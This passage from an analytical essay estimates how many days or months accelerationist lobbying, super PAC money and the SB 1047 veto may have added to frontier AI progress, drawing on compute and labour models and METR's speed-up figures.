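| 12 months | 80% | 94% |

If accelerationists had sped up AI development by six months through compute alone, more than half of today's training compute would exist because of them. Even one month is a lot to attribute to people who mostly wrote posts and essays.

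Advocates may also have drawn people into AI research, but extra labour translates into progress even less directly. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that staff working four times as fast would make AI progress only 1.75 times as fast. If the same relationship holds for small changes, the pace of progress is proportional to labour raised to the power of about 0.4. Having 10 per cent more research labour for three years would then bring progress forward by about six weeks, and having 1 per cent more would bring it forward by about four days. These figures probably overstate the advocates' effect, since hiring 10 per cent more people usually helps less than having everyone work 10 per cent faster.

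### An hour of progress for $140 million

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026). Leading the Future and its affiliates had raised about $140 million by April, or 0.02 per cent of that. If the donors had spent their money on chips instead, and all $725 billion had gone on training compute, the formula would give a gain of about one hour.

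The money could only have mattered by changing what other people did with much larger sums. To gain a month through investment, advocates would need to be responsible for about 13 per cent of the compute, even on the more favourable assumption in the table. That share of the planned spending is about $91 billion, or $650 for every dollar the super PAC raised.

Leverage on that scale is conceivable. Mark Oliphant helped to start a $2 billion bomb programme by making a flight and drawing on a good report. But the officials he spoke to had hardly begun to spend, whereas the four technology companies already had customers and rivals giving them reasons to spend. A super PAC also targets lawmakers, who offer more leverage than investors because one vote or veto can affect every company at once.

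### One veto, three estimates

For SB 1047, the formula for blocked laws is p × d, where p is the chance that the lobby decided the veto and d is the delay the bill would have caused. Guesses for both values give a range.

| Estimate | Chance that the lobby decided the veto | Delay the bill would have caused | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 1 week | About 8 hours |
| Middle | 25% | 1 month | About 8 days |
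| High | 75% | 6 months | 4.5 months |

The low estimate assumes that Newsom would almost certainly have vetoed the bill anyway, and that companies could have written the required safety protocols quickly. The high estimate counts most of the business opposition as part of the accelerationist lobby and accepts Andreessen Horowitz's warnings about the bill. It's hard to see how the bill would have caused a six-month delay, since it didn't limit the size of training runs.

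The middle estimate of eight days averages a one-in-four chance that the lobby gained a month with a three-in-four chance that it gained nothing, so a gain of exactly eight days is unlikely.

Later measures add little to the total. Congress hasn't passed preemption, so overriding state AI laws has saved no time yet, however much delay those laws might cause. The threat from the super PAC Leading the Future may have deterred some politicians from writing laws, but Transformer's *A deal not worth making* gives a reason to assign that a low probability too. It argues that the crypto industry's super PAC, the model for Leading the Future, owed its influence mostly to marketing, and that the evidence it swung elections is weak. Marketing can still sway nervous legislators, though probably less once they have seen Leading the Future lose some of its fights.

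### What METR's figures leave over

Another approach is to start with how much AI progress has sped up and subtract what other causes explain. By METR's figures, Anthropic made an extra 0.9 years of progress in one year, and AI's help with research accounts for about 80 per cent of that. The remaining 0.18 years, or about 2 months, is a rough ceiling on the combined effect of all other causes, including accelerationism.

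Those 2 months are months of progress at the old, slower pace. Without the other causes, Anthropic would still have progressed at 1.72 times its old rate and reached the same capability about five and a half weeks later. Since Δ is a difference between dates, its ceiling is closer to five and a half weeks than to 2 months.

Either way, this upper limit is uncertain. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 or 3, and the 80 per cent is a tentative guess. This table shows the remainder, in months of progress at the old pace, for other values.

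| Speed-up | AI accounts for 50% | AI accounts for 80% | AI accounts for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.8 months | 0.7 months | 0.2 months |
| 1.9 times | 5.4 months | 2.2 months | 0.5 months |
| 3 times | 12 months | 4.8 months | 1.2 months |

METR's guess of 80 per cent describes October 2026, and METR thinks other causes played a large part when the acceleration began a year earlier. AI's average share over the whole year was therefore probably lower, so the 50 per cent column deserves more attention than the guess might suggest. If the average was 50 per cent, other causes account for more than 5 months.

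thezvi notes that Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more only six weeks earlier. With AI's share fixed at 80 per cent, a speed-up of 1.5 would leave 1.2 months. The estimate of 1.4, which includes other developers' models and so is nearer to the pace of the whole frontier, would leave about 1 month.

The acceleration also may not have been steady. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had an AI model redraw METR's chart and found that the scores also fit a jump when Mythos arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. If that's right, part of the extra progress came from a jump that won't recur every year. This is one forum user's reading of a few data points.

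METR also cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate how much the models have improved, according to Infobae. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the company's research, according to NDTV, and said Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

A more serious limit is that METR's comparison contains no information about what set the earlier rate. Suppose advocacy had made Anthropic 10 per cent faster throughout the 31 months from March 2024 to October 2026. Without it, the company would have needed about 34 months to get as far, so Δ would be about 3 months. But METR's ratio would still be 1.9, because advocacy would have raised both the old and the new rate by 10 per cent.

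The ceiling also doesn't cover the effect of blocked laws, for a similar reason. A lobby that defeats a restrictive law prevents a slowdown, so the company continues at its old rate and the time saved would not appear as extra progress in METR's data.

### What would make the effect large?

Adding the guesses for compute, three years of extra research labour, and SB 1047 gives a rough total, although these routes overlap.

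| Route | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 1% more: 2 days | 5% more: 11 days | 20% more: 41 days |
| Research labour | 0.1% more: under a day | 1% more: 4 days | 10% more: 43 days |
| SB 1047 veto | 8 hours | 8 days | 137 days |
| Total | About 3 days | About 3 weeks | About 7 months |

None of these totals subtracts anything for a backlash. The high total depends on all three high guesses being right. If each had a one in ten chance of being right and they were independent, the chance of all three being right would be one in a thousand.

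More than half of the 7 months comes from SB 1047, and most of that depends on the assumed six-month delay. If the delay were one month instead, the high total would fall to three and a half months. Halving the extra compute from 20 to 10 per cent lowers the total by less than three weeks. The best way to defend a large effect would be to show how the bill would have affected a training run.

Accelerationists could have had a larger effect by making a strict licensing law less likely, though nobody drafted one. If they cut its chance by 20 percentage points, and it would have delayed the frontier by two years, the expected gain is almost 5 months. Both numbers are on the high side, because such a law would have faced many other obstacles.

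The effect would be larger still if compute growth had been about to slow and advocates had sustained it. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, three years of progress would have taken six if compute had grown at half its actual rate. But compute would then have grown about 11-fold in those three years instead of 125-fold, so advocates would have to be responsible for about 91 per cent of the compute in use at the end. Investors' confidence may have been fragile before the revenue arrived, but advocacy can hardly have accounted for that much of their investment.

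In the same model, the lead from an early discovery fades within months, because the next ideas are harder to find and the history in which it came later catches up. If the lead halved every six months, a 3-month gain would shrink to about three weeks after a year.

Self-sustaining acceleration, which Cunningham and colleagues think hasn't begun, could make such a lead permanent. If progress came to depend only on how capable AI already was, a world 3 months behind would follow the same path, 3 months later. Accelerationists would have gained only those 3 months, even though the gap in capability between the two worlds could become enormous.
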